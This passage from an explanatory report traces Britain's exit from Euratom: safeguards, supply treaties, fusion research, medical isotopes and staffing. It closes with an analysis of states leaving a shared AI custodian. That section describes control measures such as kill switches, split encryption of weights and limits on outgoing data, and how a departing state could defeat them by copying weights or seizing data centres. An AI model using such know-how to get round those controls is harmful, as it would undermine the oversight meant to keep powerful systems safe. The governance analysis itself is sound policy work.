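| Arrival | Receives confirmation from ONR | Operator records the uranium under code C | No role |
| Enrichment to 4.5% | No consent needed below 20% | Operator reports the product and the depleted uranium under code C | No role |
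| Sale | No role | Seller agrees terms with the buyer | Supply Agency concludes the contract |
| Export to the EU | Consent, normally given in advance | Exporter needs a licence and gives 30 days' notice; Britain notifies Euratom | Commission confirms that it accepts the uranium under the agreement |
| Use in the reactor | Conditions continue under Canada's agreement with Euratom | Yearly inventory for Canada still lists the depleted uranium | Inspects the fuel |

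The most important consent is for exports of uranium enriched below 20%, which Canada approves in advance on three conditions. The two governments must have named the destination through diplomatic channels and agreed on procedures, and the uranium must come under an agreement between Canada and the destination when it arrives. Euratom meets the last condition because its 1959 agreement with Canada still applies. If the governments had not named Euratom, Canada would have to approve the shipment separately.

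Before 2021, Canadian uranium could go from Capenhurst to an EU reactor while remaining under the Canada–Euratom agreement. It now passes from the Canada–UK agreement to the Canada–Euratom agreement, and the UK–Euratom agreement also applies. No step is particularly difficult, but the seller needs to plan further ahead, and a paperwork mistake can delay a delivery.

The depleted uranium also stays under Canada's conditions. Britain has to include the 89.2 tonnes in its yearly inventory for Canada, even if Capenhurst sold all the enriched uranium years ago.

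### Obligations that outlast the agreements

Under Article 82 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom*, Britain must still fulfil any specific obligations to suppliers in Euratom's agreements that apply to nuclear items in the country at the end of 2020, or make other arrangements with the supplier.

Britain's new agreements with its main suppliers can cover items already supplied under Euratom's agreements. The Canadian agreement covers Canadian items that were in Britain under Euratom's agreement when the new one took effect. Britain and the United States drew up initial inventories of the items their agreement would cover, and the Australian agreement lets the two governments decide which of the old Euratom items to include.

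Britain has no nuclear cooperation agreement with Ukraine to replace Euratom's. Article 82 of the Withdrawal Agreement, which has no end date, therefore still requires Britain to honour the conditions in Euratom's agreement for any items that were already in Britain. British companies report such material under the "P" code. If Britain broke those conditions, the EU could use the Withdrawal Agreement's dispute procedure, but Ukraine could not because it is not a party to that agreement.

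The new agreements have similar clauses. If the American agreement ended, its rules on storage, enrichment, reprocessing, resale, security, peaceful use and safeguards would continue to apply as long as the goods remained in Britain and were still usable. The main conditions of the Canadian, Australian and Euratom agreements would also continue to apply if those agreements ended.

Supplier conditions on plutonium are practically permanent. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so when the American agreement expires at the end of 2050, less than 0.1% of the plutonium-239 that Britain held at the start will have decayed. Britain can fairly easily give up its right to buy more from a supplier, but the conditions on what it has already bought end only if it uses up the material, sends it abroad with permission, makes it practically unrecoverable, or persuades the supplier to release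 it.

### What happened to trade

British reactors kept running after 2020, without the breakdown in supply that critics had feared. In 2025 ONR received the reports due under all five agreements and passed them on through DESNZ. ONR's own report gives no figures for shipments, delays or refused licences, so smaller problems for individual companies could easily have gone unnoticed.

The treaties were also ready earlier than many experts had expected. Within 20 months of giving notice to leave Euratom, Britain had signed agreements with the three suppliers that needed new ones, partly because the texts followed Euratom's and the suppliers wanted to keep selling. The delayed exit and the transition period that followed then gave Britain and the suppliers 21 months more than the original exit date would have allowed.

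Trade with the EU came closer to being disrupted. When Britain signed an agreement with Canada in November 2018, BEIS said it had concluded all the replacement agreements it needed for continuity of trade, according to World Nuclear News' *UK, Canada sign Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2018). Kwarteng made much the same claim on 16 December 2020. BEIS announced the agreement with Euratom eight days later, and World Nuclear News' *UK and Euratom sign Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* covered it at the end of that month. The claim was defensible because ministers had not included the EU among the partners they said required a treaty. But without the Euratom agreement, many shipments would probably have needed separate government assurances, which would have been slower.

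Even with the new agreements, some trade is slower. Companies should allow two months for an import licence for nuclear material. Exporters must give DESNZ and ONR at least 30 days' notice, although the amended 2019 Regulations require only 13 days before packing. A company transferring technology must notify DESNZ before the first transfer and then keep records, even if it only emails drawings. A large company with regular customers can manage these rules, but a small supplier that needs to send a part or a design at short notice will find them harder.

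Britain gained less from negotiating alone than supporters of the exit might have hoped, because the new agreements mostly preserve access it already had. It no longer has to show draft nuclear agreements to the European Commission, can adjust its terms with a supplier without waiting for Euratom's other members, and decides for itself whether to approve the resale of goods it has exported. But Britain could already make its own nuclear agreements as a Euratom member, and it had done so with China, South Korea, Russia, Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and India.

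In return, Britain gave up the bargaining power of a much larger market. A supplier that wanted to change Euratom's terms would have to negotiate with a customer that includes France and its large nuclear industry, whereas Britain now negotiates alone. No supplier appears to have exploited this so far, though the agreements are recent and most have more than 20 years to run.

The government's 2024 guidance lists eleven British agreements, five with the partners above and six that Britain had made independently. According to the web page that carries the guidance, the UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2019), an update in May 2025 only added contact information. ONR's report for 2025 lists the same five agreements with reporting duties, so the agreements that Britain made for its exit have changed little since the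 Japanese protocol took effect in September 2021.

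## Fusion research, medical isotopes and skilled staff after Euratom

Britain modelled its safeguards rules and supply treaties closely on Euratom's. It could not reproduce Euratom's research programme, common market or voting rights, because these require several countries. Fusion research was the most expensive loss, and medical isotopes caused the most public alarm.

### JET and ITER

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most designs for fusion power plants heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to more than 100 million degrees. A tokamak is a machine that uses a ring-shaped magnetic field to hold the hot gas away from its walls.

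The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak at Culham in Oxfordshire, started up in 1983. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) hosted it, Euratom paid most of the running costs, and scientists from all over Europe used it. Its much larger successor, ITER, is under construction in southern France. JET never produced more fusion energy than its heating systems put into the gas, while ITER's designers are aiming for ten times the energy put in.

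ITER has seven members: China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Euratom legally holds the European seat, and an agency called Fusion for Energy supplies Europe's share of the machine. British companies could bid for the agency's contracts because Britain belonged to Euratom.

JET kept running for three years after Euratom's rules stopped applying in Britain, and closed in December 2023. In its last experiments, late that year, it released a record 69 megajoules (about 19 kilowatt-hours) in a single pulse. The machine was 40 years old and already had a planned successor, so Brexit probably had little to do with the closure. UKAEA is now dismantling JET and using the work to learn how to decommission fusion plants.

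### How Britain lost its place in ITER

In December 2020 Britain expected to stay in ITER. The new cooperation agreement with Euratom included an article on research, and ITER announced that British participation would continue. Fusion for Energy expected Britain to become a member of the agency within about six months, which would allow British companies to sign new contracts with it and British citizens to apply for new jobs there.

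This membership depended on Britain associating with Euratom's research programme, but a dispute with the EU over Northern Ireland trade rules delayed the association. Research Professional News' *Scientists across the country frozen out of Euratom fusion energy collaborations* reported that scores of British companies' contracts for European fusion work had expired without renewal. Science minister George Freeman told MPs and peers that failure to associate would damage fusion research in Britain and Europe, according to Research Professional News' *Science minister anticipates damage to national fusion work*.

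Britain and the EU settled the Northern Ireland dispute in early 2023. The European Commission said that Britain would not have to pay for 2021 and 2022, when it was outside the EU's research programmes, World Nuclear News reported in *UK and EU continue talks over Euratom*. On 7 September the government announced that Britain would join Horizon Europe, the EU's main research fund, but stay out of the Euratom programme.

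Ministers gave two reasons for staying out of the Euratom and ITER programmes. They said in a statement, republished on the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament (2023), that the British fusion sector preferred direct investment at home. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they had also concluded that British industry's long absence from the programmes "cannot be reversed". Their case was helped by the fact that the five-year research programme had little more than two years left to run.

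The British fusion industry supported the decision but valued the ITER work it was giving up, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation*. Britain could look for another way into ITER, such as associate membership, but Russia and the other members would have to agree. By May 2024, efforts to compromise had stalled and only informal talks continued, according to Bloomberg's *World’s Biggest Nuclear-Fusion Project Plans to Reset Without UK*.

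Switzerland's experience makes the government's second reason less convincing. Switzerland is also outside the EU and spent about five years shut out of Fusion for Energy. It signed an agreement in November 2025 and rejoined the agency in January 2026, so its companies can work on ITER again, as ITER reported. A country loses contracts and experience during a long absence, but the Swiss government did not consider that a reason to stay out.

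Britain lost its automatic place in ITER when it left Euratom, and a dispute arising from Brexit kept it out until 2023. Since then, it has chosen not to rejoin.

### What Britain funded instead

The government called its alternative Fusion Futures. Together with earlier commitments, it brought public investment in fusion since 2021 to more than £1.4 billion, according to the UK government (2023). Research Professional News' *Withdrawal from EU’s Euratom nuclear programme enables UK to ‘almost double’ fusion* reported that the money would nearly double the national budget for fusion research.

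| Funding set out in | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | £126m | British fusion research |
| September 2023 | Up to £650m, until 2027 | Fusion Futures |
| March 2026 | Over £2.5bn in five years | £1.3bn for a prototype power plant, £1.2bn for UKAEA |

The amounts overlap, so they cannot be added together. For example, the 2026 figure includes £180 million for LIBRTI, a project that began under Fusion Futures. Tritium fuel is scarce, so a fusion power plant would have to make its own by surrounding the hot gas with lithium, some of which turns into tritium when neutrons hit it. LIBRTI will test ways of doing this.

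The prototype power plant, STEP, will be built on the site of a former coal power station at West Burton in Nottinghamshire. The current fusion strategy, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *A New Energy Revolution* (2026), also includes £45 million for a supercomputer and a partnership with the Italian energy company Eni to build a tritium research plant.

British laboratories and companies are probably receiving more public money than they would have under association, and the government can choose projects that suit British needs. But Britain has no share in building ITER. Companies learn to make reactor parts at that scale mainly by winning contracts for them, and British companies have missed out on ITER's contracts since 2021. Britain has lost less of the science so far because ITER is years behind schedule. Under the timetable its managers proposed in 2024, experiments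 with deuterium and tritium will not start until 2039.

Fusion Futures also left out the work on nuclear safety, radioactive waste and radiation protection that Euratom had funded alongside fusion. Freeman had warned that nuclear research could "fall through the cracks" of the government's fallback plan. In 2017 the British Medical Association's *Euratom and Brexit* had also raised the concern that Britain and the EU would be less able to share expertise on radiation research and waste disposal.

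### Britain's status in late 2026

Britain is still outside the Euratom research programme and Fusion for Energy. *Research and innovation*, a March 2026 briefing for the European Parliament (Evroux, 2026), confirmed that Britain had chosen not to join the current programme.

Published accounts conflict on Britain's status in Euratom, partly because people use "Euratom" for both the organisation and its research programme. ITER (2023) described the September 2023 decision as a permanent departure from the Euratom Community, although Britain had left it in January 2020. Bloomberg dated the departure to 2024. The Week's *How the UK still benefits from EU funds* lists Euratom among the programmes for which Britain is "eligible", but Britain has not become an associate.

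By contrast, Britain has been associated with Horizon Europe since January 2024. As of 9 January 2026, Evroux counted almost 6,000 British participations in its projects, with €1.32 billion in EU funding.

Britain's next opportunity to join the Euratom programme comes in 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the research and training programme* (2025) covers 2028 to 2032 and includes Europe's contribution to ITER. Article 8 would allow outside countries to associate with the programme. The EU hopes Britain will return to both the programme and Fusion for Energy in 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *As JET's vital role celebrated ... could UK rejoin Euratom in 2028?*.

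The British government has not committed itself, but its 2026 strategy says that Britain "remains open to collaboration with EU and ITER". After the second UK–EU summit, on 20 November 2026, the Cabinet Office's *UK/EU Summit 2026* (2026) page had separate explainers on food and plant trade, emissions trading and a youth scheme, but none on Euratom.

Britain has made fusion agreements with individual countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (September 2026) announced further agreements with the United States on computing and regulation. Several of these partners belong to ITER, but they cannot admit Britain on their own.

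### The warning about medical isotopes

Hospitals use radioactive isotopes for scans and to treat some cancers. On 10 July 2017 the Royal College of Radiologists said it was seriously concerned about access to them once Britain left Euratom. Imported isotopes were used in about half a million scans a year in Britain, and a 2010 survey had found that more than 10,000 patients a year received them as cancer treatment, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *RCR warns over post-Brexit radioisotope access*.

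The government called such reports "alarmist". BuzzFeed reported that Damian Green, standing in for Theresa May at Prime Minister's Questions, accused the radiologists of "scaremongering" for saying that the Euratom treaty covered medical isotopes. The radiologists replied that the treaty did cover them.

The radiologists were probably right about the treaty. Its nuclear common market rules ban customs controls between members on "artificial radioactive isotopes", which lawyers have taken to include medical ones, according to Full Fact's *Could leaving the European nuclear club put cancer patients at risk?*. But medical isotopes are not special fissile material. Euratom did not own them, its safeguards inspectors did not account for them, and Britain did not need a nuclear cooperation agreement to import them. Safeguards apply to the uranium that reactors irradiate to make molybdenum-99,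 an important medical isotope, but not to the molybdenum that goes to hospitals.

Green therefore had good reason to deny that isotope imports would become illegal, as imports of American reactor fuel could have. The more realistic danger was that isotopes would arrive late.

### What a delay does to an isotope

Hospitals cannot stockpile these isotopes because they decay quickly, as the public health professor Martin McKee pointed out in an article that Medical Xpress (2017) summarised. The fraction of an isotope left after a delay is 2^(−delay ÷ half-life).

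| Isotope | Main use | Half-life | Left after 24 hours | Left after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluorine-18 | PET scans | 110 minutes | 0.01% | almost none |
| Technetium-99m | Other scans | 6 hours | 6% | 0.4% |
| Molybdenum-99 | Making technetium-99m in hospitals | 66 hours | 78% | 60% |
| Iodine-131 | Treating thyroid cancer | 8 days | 92% | 84% |

Britain already made its own fluorine-18, which decays so fast that producers have to make it near the hospital. Technetium-99m is also too short-lived to import, so hospitals receive "generators" containing molybdenum-99, which decays into technetium over several days. If a generator spends an extra two days at a port, the hospital gets 40% less molybdenum. To compensate, the supplier would have to load about 66% more at the start, which costs money and uses scarce reactor output.

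The British Nuclear Medicine Society, quoted by the Royal College of Physicians, had warned about cost as well as supply. In August 2018 the health department asked suppliers to plan to send short-lived isotopes by air if Britain left without a deal, because lorries might queue at the Channel ports.

### Shortages since 2021

British hospitals ran short of technetium in October 2024 and had to postpone some scans. The High Flux Reactor at Petten, in the Netherlands, had stayed shut after staff found a deformed pipe, and other European reactors were closed at the same time. Supplies to hospitals in the EU also fell, so the closures explain this shortage much better than Brexit does. Long closures at Petten and at a Canadian reactor had caused a similar shortage in Britain in 2009 and 2010, when it was still a member of Euratom.

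If Brexit had caused the 2024 shortage, British hospitals would have received late or weakened deliveries while the reactors were working normally and hospitals in the EU were getting theirs on time. The shortage did not follow that pattern. Short delays at the border could still have raised costs or forced individual clinics to rearrange appointments without causing a national shortage.

Britain depends on foreign reactors because it has none that can make the isotopes it needs, as European Pharmaceutical Review noted. It already did so before the referendum. Most of the extra border risk came from leaving the EU's customs union and single market, since lorries from the EU would have crossed a customs border even if Britain had stayed in Euratom. Euratom's own ban on customs duties and quotas would have helped but not removed the other paperwork.

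Britain lost its part in coordinating the supply of medical isotopes when it left Euratom. After the 2009–10 shortage, the Euratom Supply Agency helped set up a European observatory that brings together governments, reactor operators and isotope suppliers. British hospitals also benefit if operators avoid closing several reactors at once, but British officials no longer have a member's say in how Euratom responds to shortages.

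### Skilled staff

The Euratom treaty removes most nationality restrictions on skilled nuclear jobs, but EU free movement already gave EU citizens a broader right to work in Britain. The new barriers to recruitment therefore came mostly from leaving the EU. If Britain had been able to stay in Euratom alone, it might have kept a narrower right to work for nuclear specialists. Since January 2021, an EU engineer without an existing right to live in Britain has generally needed a visa, usually sponsored by the employer.

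It is hard to tell how many recruits the industry has lost because of the end of free movement. The civil nuclear workforce has grown since 2021, mainly because of new power stations, so the exit did not stop companies from hiring. But that growth has also made specialists scarce, and a company that cannot find a welder or a safety engineer may be struggling because of high demand, visa rules or both. A useful test would compare how many EU citizens nuclear employers hired before and after 2021, with similar engineering industries as a control. ONR's recruitment is a poor test because it hired its first safeguards inspectors before free movement ended.

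The government has relied more on training. Fusion Futures included a new skills centre, and UKAEA aims to bring more than 2,000 people into the fusion sector through its training programme. This will help with general shortages, but an apprentice cannot quickly replace somebody who has spent 20 years designing reactor components.

British specialists lost opportunities abroad too. Fusion for Energy had expected to open new jobs to them once Britain became a member. The Northern Ireland dispute delayed membership, and in 2023 the government decided against it. Existing employees could keep their contracts.

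### Lost votes

As a Euratom member, Britain could veto the research programme, because the Council has to adopt it unanimously. The remaining members will decide the 2028–2032 programme without Britain, including the budget, the contribution to ITER and the terms on which non-members may join. Britain can negotiate its own agreement and payment if it wants to associate, but association would not give it a vote on the programme.

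Some of Euratom's other rules, such as those on selling enriched uranium to the EU and storing EU-owned nuclear material, still affect British companies. Britain used to vote on changes to these rules, but now it can only lobby member states or raise a problem under its agreements.

British hospitals' rules on protecting patients from radiation implement a 2013 Euratom directive that Britain helped to adopt. Euratom can now revise that directive without British consent. Britain does not have to follow any revision, but different standards could make equipment and research harder to share.

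These losses came directly from leaving Euratom. In exchange, Britain can change its own rules without persuading other governments, as it did with the plant-design forms in July 2026. But British companies that sell to the EU still have to deal with Euratom's rules.

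## What the British exit suggests about leaving a shared custodian of AI

Some researchers want governments to control the most powerful AI systems jointly, because a mistake or misuse in one country could harm all the others. The body that did this would be a shared custodian, as Euratom is for plutonium and enriched uranium, and a member might eventually want to leave. Britain left Euratom without a break in inspections or a collapse in trade. Whether a state could leave an AI custodian as smoothly depends on how similar its circumstances would be to Britain's.

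### Proposals for joint control

A trained AI model consists mainly of its "weights", billions or trillions of numbers that developers produce through enormous calculations on specialised chips. A custodian could hold the weights, control the chips, or do both. Most proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person.

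Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an early version of a shared custodian in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. It would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other such work. The paper does not set out the rules for enforcing the ban.

Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has a more detailed plan for joint ownership, modelled on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organisation that owned a worldwide satellite network. The founders would be the United States, Britain and seven other countries, including Japan, Germany and the Netherlands. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone, but major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half the data centres would be in the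 United States and the rest in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could read them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

The draft treaty attached to Forethought's note has no article on withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member could therefore leave only if all the other parties consented, if the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implied a right to it. Members would have to replace the treaty within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first, so an unhappy member would at least get a chance to renegotiate.

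In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach to withdrawal and wrote a strict article on it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitored smaller ones down to 10²². Countries would keep their AI chips but would have to house any group more powerful than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia model, in a monitored facility.

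A member could leave this coalition if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests, wording from older arms treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to a custodian that the coalition's leaders approved, or disable them permanently. After leaving, it would still face "protective actions" if it tried to build superintelligence, which could include sabotage and military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

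A third group of proposals would pool computing power among countries that cannot compete alone. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests a partnership of "bridge powers", mid-sized economies outside the United States and China. The partnership would build frontier models in shared data centres and avoid relying on computers in countries outside it. The executive summary does not mention withdrawal, but if a country with one of the main data centres left, the partnership could end up depending on computers in a non-member country, which it was meant to avoid.

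No shared custodian of AI appears to exist yet. The nearest thing is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was still preparing to operate. Its stated purposes are cooperation and help for developing countries, and it would not hold anybody's models or chips.

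In September the leaders of Norway and Finland launched an initiative for international control of AI (Digi.no, *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll*, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that twenty other countries signed it and the EU backed it, while the United States opposed international regulation. The proposed body would monitor AI safety, which makes it closer to the IAEA than to Euratom.

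### What made Britain's exit orderly

At least six conditions helped Britain, and the table pairs each with its nearest equivalent for AI. The comparison is an inference from the British case and does not come from the proposals.

| Condition | Britain and Euratom | A shared custodian of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 45 months from notice to the end of Euratom's rules | 12 months' notice in the draft by Scher and colleagues |
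| Measured stocks | Accounts of all civil nuclear material | Possible for chips, very hard for weights |
| A second outside inspector | The IAEA | None yet |
| Suppliers able to refuse trade | The United States, Canada and Australia | The few countries that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them |
| A regulator to build on | ONR, with a staff of about 600 | Small, new agencies |
| Little to gain by diversion | Britain already had nuclear weapons | The AI may be the reason for leaving |

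Britain needed most of its 45 months' notice to prepare. If it had left on the original date, after 24 months, ONR would have had to start with the IAEA's lower standard. The long wait was also fairly safe, because Euratom's inspectors stayed until the last day and the plutonium did not become more useful to Britain during it. With AI, the notice period could be the most dangerous part of an exit, because a government that has announced its departure still has access to shared models and research and has a new reason to copy them.

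AI also changes a great deal in 45 months. A country that completed an exit of that length in December 2026 would have given notice in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Britain's negotiators could define special fissile material in the same words as the 1957 treaty, but any list of dangerous AI models or chips that negotiators drew up in March 2023 would have been obsolete by the end.

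A departing state would probably have less of a regulator to build on than Britain had. The EU's AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit, according to the New York Times reporting that Uuk summarises, slightly more than the 30 to 35 ONR thought it needed for safeguards. But the AI Office is still working out how to do its job, while ONR's recruits joined an organisation that already regulated the same plants, and they could use Euratom's forms and methods, which inspectors had refined over decades.

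The IAEA gave other governments information about Britain that did not depend on Britain or Euratom. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would provide some of this by letting the United States and China each check compliance independently, with full access to the coalition's data. If a smaller country left, both could keep watching it through satellites and intelligence. If the United States or China left, the only well-equipped outside inspector would be its main rival, and many other governments would doubt that rival's accusations.

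Supplier pressure is the part of the British case that applies best to AI. The supply chain for AI chips is so concentrated that Scher and colleagues rely on it to track new chips. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, whereas several countries export uranium. A country that left an AI custodian on bad terms could therefore have more trouble buying new chips than Britain would have had buying uranium.

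But the pressure would act slowly. A power reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, whereas a data centre can run for several years on the chips it already has. A departing country that was refused new chips would fall behind, but it could keep using the ones it had. Refusing to sell chips would also work poorly against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading ones, though they still depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

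Britain's lack of a military motive for leaving is the hardest condition to reproduce. It already had plutonium for weapons, so other governments had little reason to think it was leaving Euratom to get more. An AI custodian would hold something every member wanted for its economy as well as its armed forces. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that comparisons with nuclear weapons put too much emphasis on its military use. On that view, a country's exit could be dangerous even if it only wanted to sell better software.

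### Why a state could keep what it gives back

ONR can detect missing plutonium because removing it reduces the amount left in the store. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place. If an employee secretly copied a custodian's only set, a stocktake the next morning would still find that set, and the material balance would show no loss. A departing state could return every disk it had received and keep a duplicate, and no inspector could prove that it had kept nothing.

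Copying is also quick. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second it would take about 13 minutes to send:

8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds

A custodian would therefore have to control how data leaves the building. If it limited a data centre's outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take at least 100 days, and somebody would have a fair chance of noticing. This works only while the custodian runs the site, because a state that seized a data centre on its territory could remove the limit or carry out the disks.

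Forethought's plan to divide the encrypted weights would help more. With nine founders, six would have to agree to decrypt them. If one left with its part, it could not decrypt the weights alone, and the other eight still could. If four left together, neither group could. But the weights have to be in usable form while the model is running, so the country hosting the data centre would be best placed to capture them. Under the plan, that is usually the United States, and Forethought includes the kill switches and encryption specifically to stop the US government from taking over the project.

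#### How fast others catch up

A departing state might not need to copy anything, because some developers publish "open-weight" models that anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May 2026 that these models had trailed the best ones companies keep to themselves by an average of four months since January.

That figure may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from May 2026 of 17 sets of test questions, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers cannot train a model on questions they haven't seen. Even a ten-month gap is less than a quarter of the time Britain took to leave Euratom.

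Both estimates apply to a world where companies may publish what they like. A custodian with a real monopoly would presumably stop that, and the gap would grow. Even so, the estimates suggest that a lead in AI gives little advantage once a well-equipped country is free to compete. Taking back a departing member's copy of a model would delay that country by months, unless the custodian also did something about its chips and researchers.

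The same speed makes a stolen copy less useful to a government that wants to compete. Plutonium stays useful for thousands of years, but a copied model loses most of its value to such a government within a year or two if the custodian keeps improving its own. Unless defences have improved, the old model can still do as much harm as on the day it was copied if someone uses it to help make a biological weapon.

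#### Counting chips

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" and that current methods of measuring its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Models are hard to count and measure, but chips are much more like fissile material. They are physical, expensive and hard to make, and a company needs thousands of them to train a leading model.

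AI chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium. An inspector can count them and check their serial numbers, which avoids the measurement error that comes with plutonium in solution. But finding them all is difficult, because no authority has a full register of the world's AI chips, whereas Euratom had records of British material going back to 1973.

Small gaps in such a register would matter. Suppose a departing country has 100,000 H100s and inspectors cannot find 1% of them. At half its rated speed for low-precision arithmetic, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so the missing 1,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's limit in under 12 days:

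10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or 11.6 days

A group of 16 chips would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations, so Scher and colleagues have good reason to set the monitoring threshold at that size. Better methods also let developers get more ability from the same computation each year, so a fixed limit would permit increasingly capable systems. The draft treaty would restrict research to try to prevent this. Uranium safeguards don't have this problem, because nobody can discover a way to make a bomb from a hundredth of the usual amount.

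The size of the departing member also matters. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 H100s, compared with 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries combined, according to Abecassis and colleagues. If Britain left an AI custodian that included the United States, the custodian would lose only a small share of its computing power, whereas a US departure might leave it with very little.

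### North Korea's withdrawal

North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better guide than Britain's to what happens when a state leaves a treaty to build what it forbids. The IAEA had asked for a special inspection after intelligence suggested that North Korea had produced undeclared plutonium. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and said that only one day of its notice period remained.

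In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey of exit clauses, Finke (2026) notes that North Korea blamed hostile American policy and an IAEA resolution for its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many other parties to the treaty do not recognise the withdrawal as valid, but this made no practical difference to the weapons programme. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, and Scher and colleagues point out that the sanctions the Security Council imposed in response were not enough to stop the programme.

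North Korea had almost none of the conditions that helped Britain. The IAEA had never been able to confirm how much plutonium North Korea had made, and its inspectors had been expelled shortly before the country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea mined its own uranium and ran a reactor that did not need enriched fuel, so foreign suppliers had little leverage over it. It also had much to gain by leaving, since it had no proven weapon. The only condition the two countries shared was that each had the nuclear material on its own territory when it left.

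The British case is less reassuring than it looks. Ownership of the plutonium passed easily because Britain already held it and the other members did not object. If they had objected, Euratom's legal ownership would not have enabled them to take the plutonium back. A custodian that owns AI models on paper but leaves them in members' data centres would likewise depend on the goodwill of any member that decided to leave.

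A country's exit from a shared AI custodian could fall anywhere between the British and North Korean cases. A country that left because it disliked the fees or wanted its own regulator would resemble Britain, while one that left because it thought it was about to lose an AI race would resemble North Korea, but with more money and better engineers. The custodian might not know which kind of exit it faced until the notice period ended.

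### Designing an exit clause

Exit clauses in comparable treaties mostly set a notice period and require the departing state to give a reason. The table gives some examples. (Finke puts the notice period of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at six months, but Article X of the treaty says three.)

| Treaty | Notice | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea, in 1993 and 2003 |
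| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, and no exit during an armed conflict involving the departing state | None |
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan's notice in 1934 ended the treaty for everybody |
| Euratom treaty | 2 years unless the parties agree otherwise | Britain |

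Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawing from an agreement to limit the computing power used to train AI. He imagines a country outside the agreement suddenly acquiring enough chips to rival the members. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave members tied to the limit while the outsider overtook them. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

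Scher and colleagues chose a 12-month notice period to protect everyone else from a departing member, by giving inspectors time to remove or disable its chips, whereas Finke's protects the member that wants to leave. Britain needed its notice period for a third purpose, to hire inspectors and negotiate treaties. A single notice period cannot serve all three purposes well. A clause could instead end a state's membership only once inspectors had certified its chips and its new regulator was working. Britain's exit had a fixed date, and Parliament's attempts to make it depend on finished agreements achieved very little.

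North Korea's one-day notice suggests a simpler fix. A state that suspends its withdrawal should have to restart the notice period if it later decides to leave. Without that rule, a government can serve most of its notice, win concessions for staying, and keep the option of leaving with almost no warning.

The requirement to give up chips is the most ambitious part of any of these proposals and the most likely to fail when it is needed. A government that believes its supreme interests are in danger is unlikely to ship its best computers abroad during its last year of membership. The threat of military action may persuade a small country, but it is much less believable against a nuclear power. A coalition that made the threat and then did nothing would be weaker than before.

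Scher and colleagues see the problem and list some stronger devices:

- American and Chinese officials could put kill switches in each other's chip clusters.
- Factories could build new chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries to keep working.
- Members could place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy them if the owner withdrew.

The locks would make chips more like reactor fuel, since a country that left would need its former partners' consent to keep running the chips it already owned. These locks would have to be in place before any country wanted to leave, which would presumably mean replacing most chips now in use. A determined state with physical possession of the chips would also look for ways to break the locks.

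### Easy or hard to leave

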